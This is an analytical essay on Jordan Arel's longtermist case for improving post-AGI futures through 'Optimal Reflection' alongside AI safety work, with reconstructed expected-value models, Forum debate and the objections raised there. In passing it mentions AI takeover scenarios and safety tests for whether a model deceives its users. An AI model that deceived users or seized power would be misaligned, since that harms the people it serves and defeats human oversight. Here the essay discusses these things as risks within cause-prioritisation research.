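# Jordan Arel's case for working on good futures after AGI, beyond reducing existential risk

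## Background: survival, flourishing and how Arel came to the question

Jordan Arel is an independent researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He argues that people who care about the far future should work on improving the future humanity will have if it survives advanced artificial intelligence, as well as on its chances of survival. He thinks humanity could survive and still miss most of the value the future could hold, and that so few people work on this problem that one more could achieve a great deal.

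Arel's argument belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. If civilization lasts for millions of years or spreads beyond Earth, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so anything that changes their prospects matters enormously. In practice, most longtermists have focused on preventing catastrophes. The danger that concerns them most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

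### Extinction, existential risk and lock-in

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is the broader chance of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, whether by extinction or in some other way. In *Announcing*, a post that opened a Forum debate on these questions, Tremlett (2025) gave the examples of a future full of suffering, rule by an immortal dictator, and permanent confinement to pre-industrial scarcity. Read literally, the definition also covers a pleasant civilization that permanently stalls at a tenth of its potential. Work on reaching a good future is then part of work on existential risk, so comparing the two means comparing a part with the whole. In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, Arel (2025) therefore says "extinction" when he compares causes, and he uses AI safety work to represent extinction prevention.

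Arel calls the alternative "trajectory change", which means raising the value of the long-term future in ways other than preventing extinction. The philosopher Nick Beckstead originally counted extinction prevention as one kind of trajectory change. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, excluded it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and Arel does the same.

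A lock-in is an event or process that permanently narrows the range of possible futures. Extinction is the clearest example. Arel also lists deliberate lock-ins, such as a group with a decisive advantage imposing its values on everyone else, or a race to settle space at close to the speed of light. Others would be accidental, such as the spread of a technology that nobody can un-invent. He includes some that could be good, such as the lock-in of values that everyone accepts after exhaustive reflection. Both sides of his comparison depend on some kind of lock-in because without one, he reasons, later events would probably reverse any gains people make now in safety or values.

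Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how much is at stake (importance, or scale), how far extra effort would help (tractability), and how little effort there is already (neglectedness). Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. One more researcher enlarges a field of ten people by 10%, but a field of a thousand by only 0.1%, and the first people in a field can usually pick the easier problems.

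### The Better Futures thesis

The fullest statement of the position Arel shares is *Better Futures*, a series of essays MacAskill published in August 2025 for the research institute Forethought. MacAskill (2025) divides improving the future into "Surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophe, and "Flourishing", which means improving the future that follows. He places work on Flourishing in the same range of priority as work on Surviving but does not rank it higher.

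A supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), turns this division into a formula. Set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Let S be the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F the expected value of the future if humanity does get through. Worlds that fail contribute almost nothing, so:

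expected value ≈ S × F

Forethought's example puts S at 80% and F at 10%, which MacAskill calls close to his own views.

| Change | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | |
| Ten more points of S | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ten more points of F | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Best feasible future whenever humanity survives | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

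Each gain is multiplied by the other factor, so a percentage point of F is worth S/F times as much as a point of S, which here is eight times. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating all risk to survival, and raising it to 100% would be worth 36 times as much.

These ratios depend heavily on the inputs. With S at 65% and F at 50%, Forethought finds that raising F by one point is worth only 1.3 times as much as raising S by one point; with S at 99% and F at 1%, it is worth 99 times as much. For someone who thinks survival is less likely than a good outcome given survival, raising S is worth more. The formula also assumes that F is positive. On this model, anyone who expects the future to hold more suffering than happiness would have no reason to want S raised.

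Forethought adds an argument that pushes the ratio further towards F. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Average F is 10% and average risk is 20%, as before. But if somebody's work did avert a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, and the expected value of the future they saved is 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of the value calculated from the averages. The effect depends on danger and bad management going together. Forethought grants that some dangers could have the opposite effect. If AI can do a great deal with little computing power, takeover is more likely, but the best uses of that computing power are also worth more.

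This arithmetic leaves out how hard each gain is to achieve. Raising F by ten points might be a hundred times harder than raising S by ten points, and MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his position.

The eightfold advantage depends on assuming a low F, and would disappear if F were 80%. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low estimate in "No Easy Eutopia", the second essay of the series. They define a eutopia as a future worth at least 90% of the best feasible one, and argue that it is a narrow target which a society is unlikely to hit without aiming at it. They consider a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time are all wonderfully happy and free, war is gone and nature is restored. Such a world could still lose most of its potential value through a single flaw. The society might keep a vast population of digital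 minds as property. It might give distant star systems to whoever grabbed them first, or never leave the solar system, when a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more. It might also adopt the wrong theory of what makes a life go well, and fill the future with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge when those things matter, or with rich and striving lives when bliss is what matters.

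Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many such factors, so that one very low score greatly lowers the overall value however well the rest turn out. Arel based his October 2025 argument on the same multiplicative idea. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that past societies seldom noticed their worst failings. For example, slavery and the subjugation of women often looked normal to people at the time.

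They concede that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. This is partly because of how they measure value. On their scale, one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin flip between the better future and extinction is better than the certainty of the worse one. Accepting "no easy eutopia" therefore means believing that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction has more expected value than the certainty of many futures that almost anyone would find marvelous. They do not say that anyone should take the gamble. An F of 10% need not describe a bad world, since F measures value relative to a very high ceiling.

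The boundary between S and F also depends on the height of that ceiling. Forethought counts a world as lost if its value is essentially guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI with worthless goals normally counts as a loss even if some people live on, so S covers more than avoiding extinction. If value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, a contented civilization that had bound itself to stay near the Sun would also count as a failure to survive. People with different moral views may therefore be referring to different events when they estimate S and F.

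### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, which he defined in August 2025 as a condition "where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they may be". He does not want anyone to pick an ideal society now and build it, because past utopias have aged badly. Arel has said that his unpublished book is about the same idea.

MacAskill (2026) gave a fuller account in January 2026. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He draws a comparison with a teenager who has no idea what career to follow but can still tell that a good education will keep options open. A footnote defines a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Under the illustrative figures above, the present world's expected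 value is 0.08, so the threshold of 0.5 is more than six times as high.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which focuses on a particular end-state, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time and so helps little when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes things useful to almost any society, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. It also includes conditions for steering society well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. He and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable and safe period for working out what a good future would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia.

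On the Forum, David Mathers asked why people who have been so poor at describing utopia should do any better with viatopia. The teenager comparison is a fairly good answer for abundance and peace, but a weaker one for deliberation. Wei Dai raised a harder objection about deliberation, which is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thought that settling this would take at least some kind of breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

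### From a book draft to a debate week

Arel came to these questions from outside the effective altruism movement. After studying psychology and social entrepreneurship, he wrote the first draft of a book in the summer of 2021. Each chapter covered a different strategy for protecting humanity, and he called the book "Ways to Save the World" at some times and "Paths to Utopia" at others. He had come across effective altruism some years earlier, but thought it focused too much on giving to charities and so would not produce lasting change. In January 2022 he encountered it again through a student group at the University of Southern California and was surprised to find a community already working on existential risk. He moved to Berkeley that summer to work on longtermist projects.

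Effective altruists' choice of strategy puzzled Arel (2022). He distinguished targeted longtermism, which addresses particular dangers such as AI or engineered pandemics, from broad longtermism, which tries to make humanity wiser and better coordinated against dangers of every kind. He cited figures from Benjamin Todd, a prominent effective altruist, that put broad work at under 1% of the movement's resources, although its members said on average that it should have 9%. He also drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which advanced technology may make destruction easier than defense. If this is right, he thought, countering threats one by one will eventually fail, and only a profound change in society could be enough.

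Much of this early case was about survival. Arel later described trajectory change as half of the book, but in 2022 he presented the draft chiefly as a set of ways to prevent existential catastrophe, and he admitted that he had not taken AI very seriously as a threat in it. The question of what survival would be worth became more prominent later. He was encouraged by *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill treated trajectory change as comparable in importance to preventing extinction. In July 2024 Arel published a series of posts on "artificial wisdom". By his own account, he also asked sometime in 2024 for a debate week on trajectory change and how its importance compares with that of extinction risk.

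The Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025. Tremlett, who ran it, said the topic was chosen because the longtermist label was fading. Tremlett argued that people can justify preventing extinction without any special philosophy, so projects to improve the future in other ways were dropping out of the conversation. Users placed themselves on a scale according to whether they thought that, on the margin, reducing the chance of our extinction is better than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant the best use of the next uncommitted person or funder, so users also had to consider how tractable each kind of work was.

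The Forum displayed the final vote in a round-up post, *Best of*. Arel reports that the mean and median were about the same and "barely" favored improving the futures in which humanity survives. He took this as a sign that many people might be willing to do such work.

The comments in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) give reasons to be careful with that reading. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human but survived might not count. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose work Arel draws on, therefore voted on the better-futures side while saying that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly the other way. Several others who favored better futures mainly wanted to prevent suffering. Because voters read the question so differently,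 their near-even split is weak evidence of how many would take up the work Arel has in mind.

Many who put extinction first did so because they thought it was more tractable. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought that improving good futures was "probably higher importance, but much less tractable". Nick Laing asked for an example of an effort from twenty years ago that was aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to fear extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Arel had begun his own essay for the week, but it grew too long to finish by the deadline, and on 29 June he posted a summary and asked for reviewers.

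## June 2025: comparing work on reflection with work on AI safety

In his June summary, Arel compared one more person working on AI safety with one more working on "Optimal Reflection", his name for a thorough effort to decide what humanity should do with its future. Using a preliminary mathematical model, he estimated that reflection work was plausibly five times as valuable in expectation. The summary was a draft for review, and he said he did not endorse any of its conclusions at that point.

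### What Optimal Reflection is

Arel borrows the term "crucial consideration" from Bostrom and uses it for any factor that could materially change the value of the future and that people must understand to act well. Of the possible processes for examining all such considerations and turning the results into a strategy, Arel calls the one with the highest expected value Optimal Reflection. Expected value depends on feasibility as well as the quality of the answers, so a perfect inquiry that no government would allow has a low expected value.

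Arel names three candidates. In MacAskill and Ord's Long Reflection, humanity would put off irrevocable decisions for a period that could last from centuries to millions of years. Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, a powerful AI would work out what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on it. The third, Good Reflective Governance, comes from Cotton-Barratt's essay *Beyond Maxipok*. It needs no separate era of reflection, because institutions would keep examining their own goals and take up new questions as they arose. These are very different undertakings, and a breakthrough that made one feasible might not help with the others.

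Arel expects reflection to be worth far more than "narrow" work on areas such as space governance or artificial sentience, because its goal is to get every crucial consideration right at once. Some of that advantage comes from the definition, since a process that people select for having the highest expected value cannot be a bad choice. They still have to identify and build that process.

He would start small, with "meta-reflection" and "seed reflection". Meta-reflection is research into how to design the process. Seed reflection is an early arrangement that reliably grows into the full inquiry, which he calls "deep reflection". He later used Deep Reflection as the name for the whole subject. He regards viatopia as a worldwide form of seed reflection, and perhaps the most politically feasible short-term target.

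Cotton-Barratt is more cautious about timing. In *Beyond Maxipok* he compares good reflective governance to a basin of attraction, a state that tends to persist once the world has entered it. Extinction and a thoughtful dictatorship that reflects forever on the wrong values are also basins. He thinks it is too early to try to reach good reflective governance within the "planning horizon", because nobody yet knows what a good process requires. That horizon is usually less than twenty years, and faster technological change could shorten it. For now, he would encourage truth-seeking and cooperation, and study what good reflective governance might look like. Arel thinks humanity may have only a small window in which to lock in both safety and reflection, and notes that forecasts often put most of the risk from AI two to ten years away. If Arel is right, people may have to commit to a process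 before they understand it.

### The break-even conditions

Arel considers reflection work plausibly competitive with preventing extinction if four conditions hold:

- Optimal Reflection is at most 33% likely, and "extinction security", meaning permanent safety from avoidable extinction, is at least 44% likely.
- Successful reflection would make the future at least ten times as valuable.
- Reflection is at least as tractable as extinction security on the current margin.
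- Reflection work does not significantly raise the risk of extinction.

These are thresholds and not forecasts. At exactly these values, he says, the two kinds of work are equally good. The post does not derive the percentages, but a simple reconstruction reproduces them. Let s be the chance of survival, r the chance of successful reflection given survival, and k the number of times more valuable a future with reflection is than one without it. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without reflection is worth 1, the expected value of the future is:

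V = s(1 + (k − 1)r)

A small increase in s is worth 1 + (k − 1)r per unit, and a small increase in r is worth (k − 1)s. The two are equal when:

s − r = 1/(k − 1)

If reflection makes the future ten times better, a percentage point of survival and a point of reflection are worth the same when the chance of survival is one ninth, or about 11 percentage points, higher than the chance of reflection. That is the gap between 44% and 33%, which make a point of survival worth 3.97 and a point of reflection worth 3.96. The match also shows that Arel's 33%, which his wording leaves ambiguous, is the chance of reflection given survival. If it were the chance of both surviving and reflecting, r would be 75%, and a point of survival would be worth nearly twice as much as a point of reflection.

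The formula is a version of Forethought's S × F model in which a surviving world has only two possible outcomes. It also implies something Arel calls counterintuitive, that working on reflection would be only 4/3 times as valuable as working on extinction security even if reflection made the future infinitely better. People have to survive to reflect, so the more reflection would improve the future, the more valuable survival becomes too. As k grows without limit, the ratio of the two values approaches s/r, which is 0.44/0.33, or 4/3.

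That low ceiling is a product of the percentages he chose, as the following reconstructed figures show.

| s | r | k | Value of raising s | Value of raising r | Reflection's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 33% | 10 | 3.97 | 3.96 | 1.0 |
| 44% | 33% | no limit | – | – | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 10 | 1.90 | 7.20 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 70% | 10 | 7.30 | 7.20 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
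| 80% | 1% | 10 | 1.09 | 7.20 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 1% | no limit | – | – | 80 |

Anyone who thinks good reflection is very unlikely should therefore care a lot about how large the gain would be. Arel seems to lean towards thinking it unlikely. In a 2026 comment on his Forum profile, he worried that a comprehensive reflection process "may not be very likely by default".

Confidence that people will reflect well anyway, by contrast, weakens the case for work on reflection. If the chance of survival is 80%, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the chance of reflection is 70%. If reflection would only double the value of the future, work on it can never be more valuable than safety work, since even a tie would require certain survival and no chance of reflection. And no gain, however large, favors work on reflection when the chance of reflection is at least as high as the chance of survival.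 Deep pessimism about AI therefore also weakens the case for work on reflection. With a 90% chance of extinction and a tenfold gain, adding a percentage point to the chance of reflection is worth 0.9, while adding one to the chance of survival is worth at least 1.

The same arithmetic shows how strict the fourth condition is. At Arel's break-even values, a project that raised r by one point and lowered s by one point would achieve nothing. With s at 80% and r at 10%, it could lower s by about 3.6 points before doing net harm. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a more general formula for such trade-offs, in which P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, x an action and b doing nothing useful:

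change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs. In the paper's example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable by reducing moral diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. The terms are +1% and −5% of the future's value, so the world government would do more harm than good despite making extinction less likely.

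Arel treats AI safety as a stand-in for preventing extinction, which is open to challenge. In the comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill wrote that AI safety is not about extinction in the relevant sense, because an AI that took power would still spread to the stars and would probably leave some humans alive. If so, failure need not be worth 0. If it were worth half as much as survival without reflection, a point of s at Arel's break-even values would be worth 3.47 instead of 3.97, which would put reflection about 14% ahead. If a takeover would instead fill the future with suffering, the correction would favor AI safety.

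### Why the headcount decides the comparison

Arel compares the two causes by how hard each percentage point is to gain. He thinks success in either matters enormously, so he would send the next person wherever that person can make more progress. He estimates very roughly that 1,200 people work on AI safety and 100 or fewer on Optimal Reflection. He expects many easy tasks to remain in such a small field, including founding a first organization devoted entirely to the subject. Early attempts would also give people a better idea of how tractable the work is.

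A smaller headcount makes an extra person more valuable only if returns diminish, and how much more depends on how fast they diminish. Cotton-Barratt showed how returns could become logarithmic. If a field has about equal numbers of problems that take ten, a hundred and a thousand units of effort, and the harder ones are no more valuable to solve, then each doubling of total resources yields roughly the same benefit. One extra person's contribution is then inversely proportional to the size of the field. On Arel's count, that person would achieve twelve times as much in reflection as in AI safety, provided that doubling either field would gain the same number of percentage points. But Cotton-Barratt claims this pattern only for a field's central productive range, which reflection, with a hundred people and no agreed research program, may not have reached yet.

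The advantage shrinks if returns fall more slowly. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* cites a model that the funder Open Philanthropy used for grants through the charity evaluator GiveWell, in which the value of extra money falls with an exponent of 0.375, compared with 1 for logarithmic returns. Applying the lower exponent to Arel's headcount cuts the advantage from 12 to about 2.5. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions the assumption of diminishing returns itself. It suggests that there is less reason to expect them in altruistic work than in a competitive market, and that returns may even increase. The first people in a field have few colleagues to learn from and few jobs to move on to, so the thousandth person might well achieve more than the tenth.

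Work can also be neglected because it is difficult. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion during the March debate week, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. One user pointed out that more people will want to prevent extinction than to improve the far future, which gives extinction work more allies and leaves work on the far future more neglected. MacAskill agreed, but thought that neglectedness outweighed tractability.

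Arel expects winning over decision-makers to be the hardest part, and admits that AI safety advocates have concrete proposals for governments while advocates of reflection still have to design theirs. One of his ideas is an "existential compromise" in which advanced AI could let everyone on Earth live in almost any utopia they chose, using a trivial share of the universe's resources. In return, nobody would leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until reflection was complete. He also hopes for help from AI companies, whose values he thinks are close to those behind Optimal Reflection. But their stated ideals are weak evidence that they would accept a long delay in using what they had built.

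The post does not include the model behind the "five times" figure. In the reconstruction, Arel's break-even values with logarithmic returns give an advantage of 12, while 80% survival and 10% reflection give about 45. The slower GiveWell rate lowers the break-even case to 2.5. Five is within that range, and Arel may have reached it by discounting for difficulty, but readers cannot check this without his inputs. In May 2026, when the full essay was still unpublished, he mentioned the "lower tractability of trajectory change" in a comment on Hutchinson's post, but added that too few people had looked at the work to say how tractable it was.

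### Whether reflection can wait

One objection to working on reflection now is that people cannot reflect if they are dead, so it would be better to prevent extinction first and leave reflection to whoever survives. Arel accepts that reflection matters only if AI alignment, or some other safety strategy, succeeds. When he had asked at the symposium what the case for trajectory change depended on, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to the development of advanced AI, replied that such work probably has no time to produce results if extinction is both near and likely. A reader of the Forethought newsletter argued more mildly that people should deal with existential risk first if it is especially high in the next few years. Forethought replied that this holds only if the less urgent problem will be less neglected later, and that the case for putting it off is "generally overstated".

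Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, tried to answer Colbourn with numbers. He assumed that extinction is 90% likely and that the best futures are a thousand times better than what survivors would achieve by default. Preventing extinction would then multiply expected value by ten. John put the multiplier for securing the best future at 100, but it should be 1,000, because he forgot that the 90% risk also lowers the starting value. He added that people could not leave the task to their descendants, who must be bad at it if the default future is only a thousandth as good as the best, but this argument assumes what was in dispute. When Colbourn asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the thousandfold gain forever, John conceded that the figure was "super arbitrary", though he pointed to one argument for it in his *Power Laws of Value*.

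Arel replies that a leading group of humans could lock in its values before an AI takeover becomes a threat, because it could combine moderately powerful AI with the advantages it already has, whereas an AI would have to build up its power from scratch. Later people would then have nothing left to decide, even if AI safety had been solved first. The scenario is plausible, but Arel doesn't estimate how likely it is. MacAskill told the symposium that he considered lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, either through institutions that AI enforces or because settled star systems prove easy to defend. Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, had the opposite gut reaction. Hutchinson suspects that the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade over time. She grants that AI could make a dictator immortal, but points out that new technology has often upset the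 balance of power.

Even if Arel is right about the order of events, the most urgent task might be to stop anyone from seizing power. That would keep reflection possible, and people could do it without knowing how to design a process of reflection.

Waiting also depends on survivors who are able and willing to reflect. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this point about futures of extreme suffering. Some people who are unsure whether the future will be good still defend preventing extinction, because later generations can always decide to end civilization. But a society that could reflect carefully and act together on its conclusions would be unlikely to become a dystopia. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect indifferent or malicious agents to cause most of the harm, and such agents would make worse decisions than people can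 make today.

The argument is less decisive for the mediocre futures that concern Arel, since people in a free and comfortable society might still be able to reflect and only lack the desire to. The post's author does not expect careful reflection even in futures that go fairly well, but considers this more open to debate. Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the post, thinks that keeping options open still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

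## October 2025: why survival may leave most value unrealized

Arel's June comparison assumed that successful reflection might make the future at least ten times better. In a series of Forum essays called *Building Cooperative Viatopia*, he explained why he expects such a large gain. He wrote the series in October 2025 for a competition on the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. He planned six essays and published four, and the second contains most of the theory. Arel drafted the series with an AI model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and edited it heavily. He warned that subtle errors and overstatements may remain in the revised versions of 31 October.

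### Many ways to lose most of the value

Arel divides crucial considerations into four kinds. Normative ones concern what is good, such as whether digital minds have moral status. Empirical ones concern how the world works, including how societies change over very long periods. Strategic ones concern how to act, such as how to make progress while keeping options open. Epistemic ones concern how people find things out, such as which institutions help a society discover the truth.

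Arel thinks there may be dozens of these considerations or over a hundred, and that some could change the value of the future by a factor of two, ten or more. He expects their effects to multiply, so several serious mistakes could remove nearly all of that value. The competition draft stated without qualification that the effects multiply, but in the revision he writes only that the considerations "seem to interact multiplicatively in expectation".

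An illustration, with numbers that are not Arel's, shows how quickly the losses build up. Suppose there are 20 independent considerations, humanity has an even chance of getting each one right, and each mistake halves the value of the future. On average, each consideration then preserves 75% of the value, so:

expected value = 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3% of the maximum

A typical future in this example contains ten mistakes and is worth about 0.1% of the maximum. The chance of making no mistakes is roughly one in a million. F on Forethought's scale would be higher, about 1.3%, because even a future at the 99.99th percentile would contain two mistakes and be worth only a quarter of the maximum.

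The result depends heavily on the assumption that the 20 considerations are independent. If humanity got either all of them right or all of them wrong, still with even odds, the expected value would be about 50%. Real considerations are probably partly correlated, since a society that is good at finding the truth will tend to get many of them right.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also multiply factors, but theirs are qualities the future itself must have, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In the toy model of Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03 and the best feasible future is worth about 0.48. An average future therefore achieves around 6.5% of what is feasible, so five factors are enough to bring F below MacAskill's example of 10%.

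Arel includes such qualities but adds the strategic, empirical and epistemic questions people must answer to reach a good future. He infers that the task is even more complex than Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest. But the longer list makes double counting easy. If a bad institution matters because it leads people to mistreat digital minds, multiplying by one penalty for the institution and another for the mistreatment counts the same loss twice. The figure of "over a hundred" is more believable as a count of questions worth studying than of separate multipliers.

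### From many considerations to comprehensive reflection

Arel thinks comprehensive reflection could be worth orders of magnitude more than narrow work, partly because the considerations multiply together. In the illustration, guaranteeing that humanity gets one of the 20 considerations right raises the expected value by a third, from 0.32% to 0.42% of the maximum. Guaranteeing all 20 multiplies the original value by about 315. Each success is worth more when the others are already in place, so the first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds 25 points.

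His other reason is "complex cluelessness", the difficulty of knowing whether an action's many indirect effects are good or bad overall. A campaign for a particular form of government might succeed and still do great damage through effects that nobody had examined. Arel expects a comprehensive process to catch more of these effects.

Neither reason is enough to decide what someone should do now. Only a civilization that gets nearly everything right would achieve the enormous gains, and one more researcher may bring ours only slightly closer to that. Setting up a process of reflection is also an intervention in a complicated world and has side effects.

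The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney raise a similar doubt in their chapter of the collection Arel discusses in his first essay. They think the case for "expansive" longtermism, which would judge almost every decision by its effect on the far future, is much more speculative than the case for targeted work against dangerous technologies. Arel largely agrees, but he thinks the difficulty is a lack of information, and he expects AI to help researchers analyze hundreds of possible interventions and how they interact.

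### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman argued in August 2025 that if the future is that fragile, improving it may be close to hopeless. He was commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) and did not mention Arel, but Arel treats the comment as a critique of his own framework. Arel says he is unsure he can do the comment justice and notes that Shulman has since retracted it.

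Shulman argued that if a future's value is the product of many factors, people will still get many of them wrong after any intervention, so the future will still be an extreme failure. Raising its value tenfold might take it from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. He thought far more was at stake in worlds where better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth lead society to get things right systematically. The priority would then be to prevent anything that might wreck that success, such as a permanent dictatorship under a human or an AI.

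Suppose, again for illustration, that only two considerations matter, with the same even odds and the same penalty for a mistake. The expected value is then 0.75², or about 56% of the maximum. Someone who thinks this world and the 20-consideration world are equally likely should expect over 99% of the value to come from the two-consideration world. Guaranteeing that one consideration is handled correctly adds about 19 percentage points in the two-consideration world, but only about a tenth of a point in the 20-consideration world. The two worlds would contribute equally to expected value only if the 20-consideration world were about 177 times as likely.

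The comparison changes if an intervention improves every consideration at once:

| Chance of getting each consideration right | Value with 2 considerations | Value with 20 | Value with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 64% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising every chance from 50% to 60% gains about eight points in the two-consideration world and less than one point with 20 considerations, which is consistent with Shulman's argument. Raising every chance to 90% gains roughly 35 points in both, so a sufficiently thorough process would be worth about as much in the fragile world as in the robust one. But with 100 considerations, almost no value is realized even at 90% reliability.

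MacAskill accepted much of the objection. He thought Shulman was right if value depends on 100 factors, but "maybe not" if it depends on five, so the best opportunities might lie where value depends on few factors. People could also focus on worlds where society already has all but one factor right, or improve several factors together. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor.

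In their essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse had already used similar reasoning to argue against seizing power to promote one's own values. If people's values will never converge, someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would gain only about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. If values do converge under good conditions, and S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by little more than a millionth would gain as much value. They recommend acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is possible.

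MacAskill questioned part of Shulman's conclusion. A world can be robust because its people find the right values and act on them, or because the correct moral theory is easy to satisfy. He thought Shulman's argument worked in the first case. In the second, he saw a problem in comparing worlds, because the best outcome under an easily satisfied theory may matter less than the best outcome under a demanding one. The illustration assumes that both worlds have the same maximum value. If the fragile world's maximum were 177 times as large, the two worlds would have equal expected value.

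Arel replies that the robust worlds Shulman describes probably have better ways of finding the truth, and that people can help create them. He wants to automate "macrostrategy", research into the largest questions about humanity's direction, so that AI can analyze far more considerations than people could alone. He hopes this will lead to interventions on a few broad features of society that put people in a better position to make the next improvement. He also thinks researchers can find good proxies for progress, as he believes AI safety researchers have done for preventing catastrophe.

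This answers the charge of hopelessness better than it answers Shulman's point about priorities. One reliable method of inquiry could settle many questions together, which would make the considerations less independent and the future less fragile. But then it would matter much less whether the list contains 20 considerations or 200, and Arel would be trying to create a few broad conditions under which other things tend to go right, which is close to what Shulman recommends.

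The hope of finding good proxies is the weakest part of the reply. Safety researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, but nobody has seen a civilization reach a near-best future, so it is hard to check which early signs predict one.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) also responds to the view that only a narrow path leads to the best futures. It argues that this literature pays too little attention to how institutions steer societies towards or away from disaster. Choosing the right institutions may therefore matter more than imagining the best end-state. Arel could accept this, since viatopia is a condition for finding a good future rather than a picture of one, but the argument gives him a reason to start with institutions already known to correct mistakes.

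### Will direction become the scarce thing?

Arel bases his case for starting now on what he calls the instrumental commoditization thesis. He expects advanced AI to make it easy to carry out almost any policy, technology or institutional design that people can specify clearly, so the harder problem will be deciding what they want. He also expects leaders under pressure to adopt whatever designs are ready, because considering every alternative would take too long. People who develop good proposals before AI becomes that capable could therefore have unusual influence.

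Arel draws on Beckstead to explain why values matter so much. People with the right values can work out later how to act on them, whereas those with the wrong values may go further wrong until nothing is left that would make them change course.

Software is a useful early test because AI has changed it faster than most other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of recorded code changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but their total use did not.

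Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to "weak links", stages such as review and release that still depend on people. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at these stages. In their model, even unlimited automation of coding would produce only a limited increase in finished software.

These findings support Arel's general idea that when AI makes one kind of work easy, the work it cannot do becomes the constraint. But much of what held developers back was checking and finishing, which are parts of implementation. A new political institution would probably have more such stages than an app, because people must negotiate it, pass laws and continue to trust it. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software, and future models may need less human review, so the evidence is a limited test of Arel's forecast.

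AI may also take over much of the choice of direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its model Claude, describes a project in which AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Humans still chose the problem and how to score the answers.

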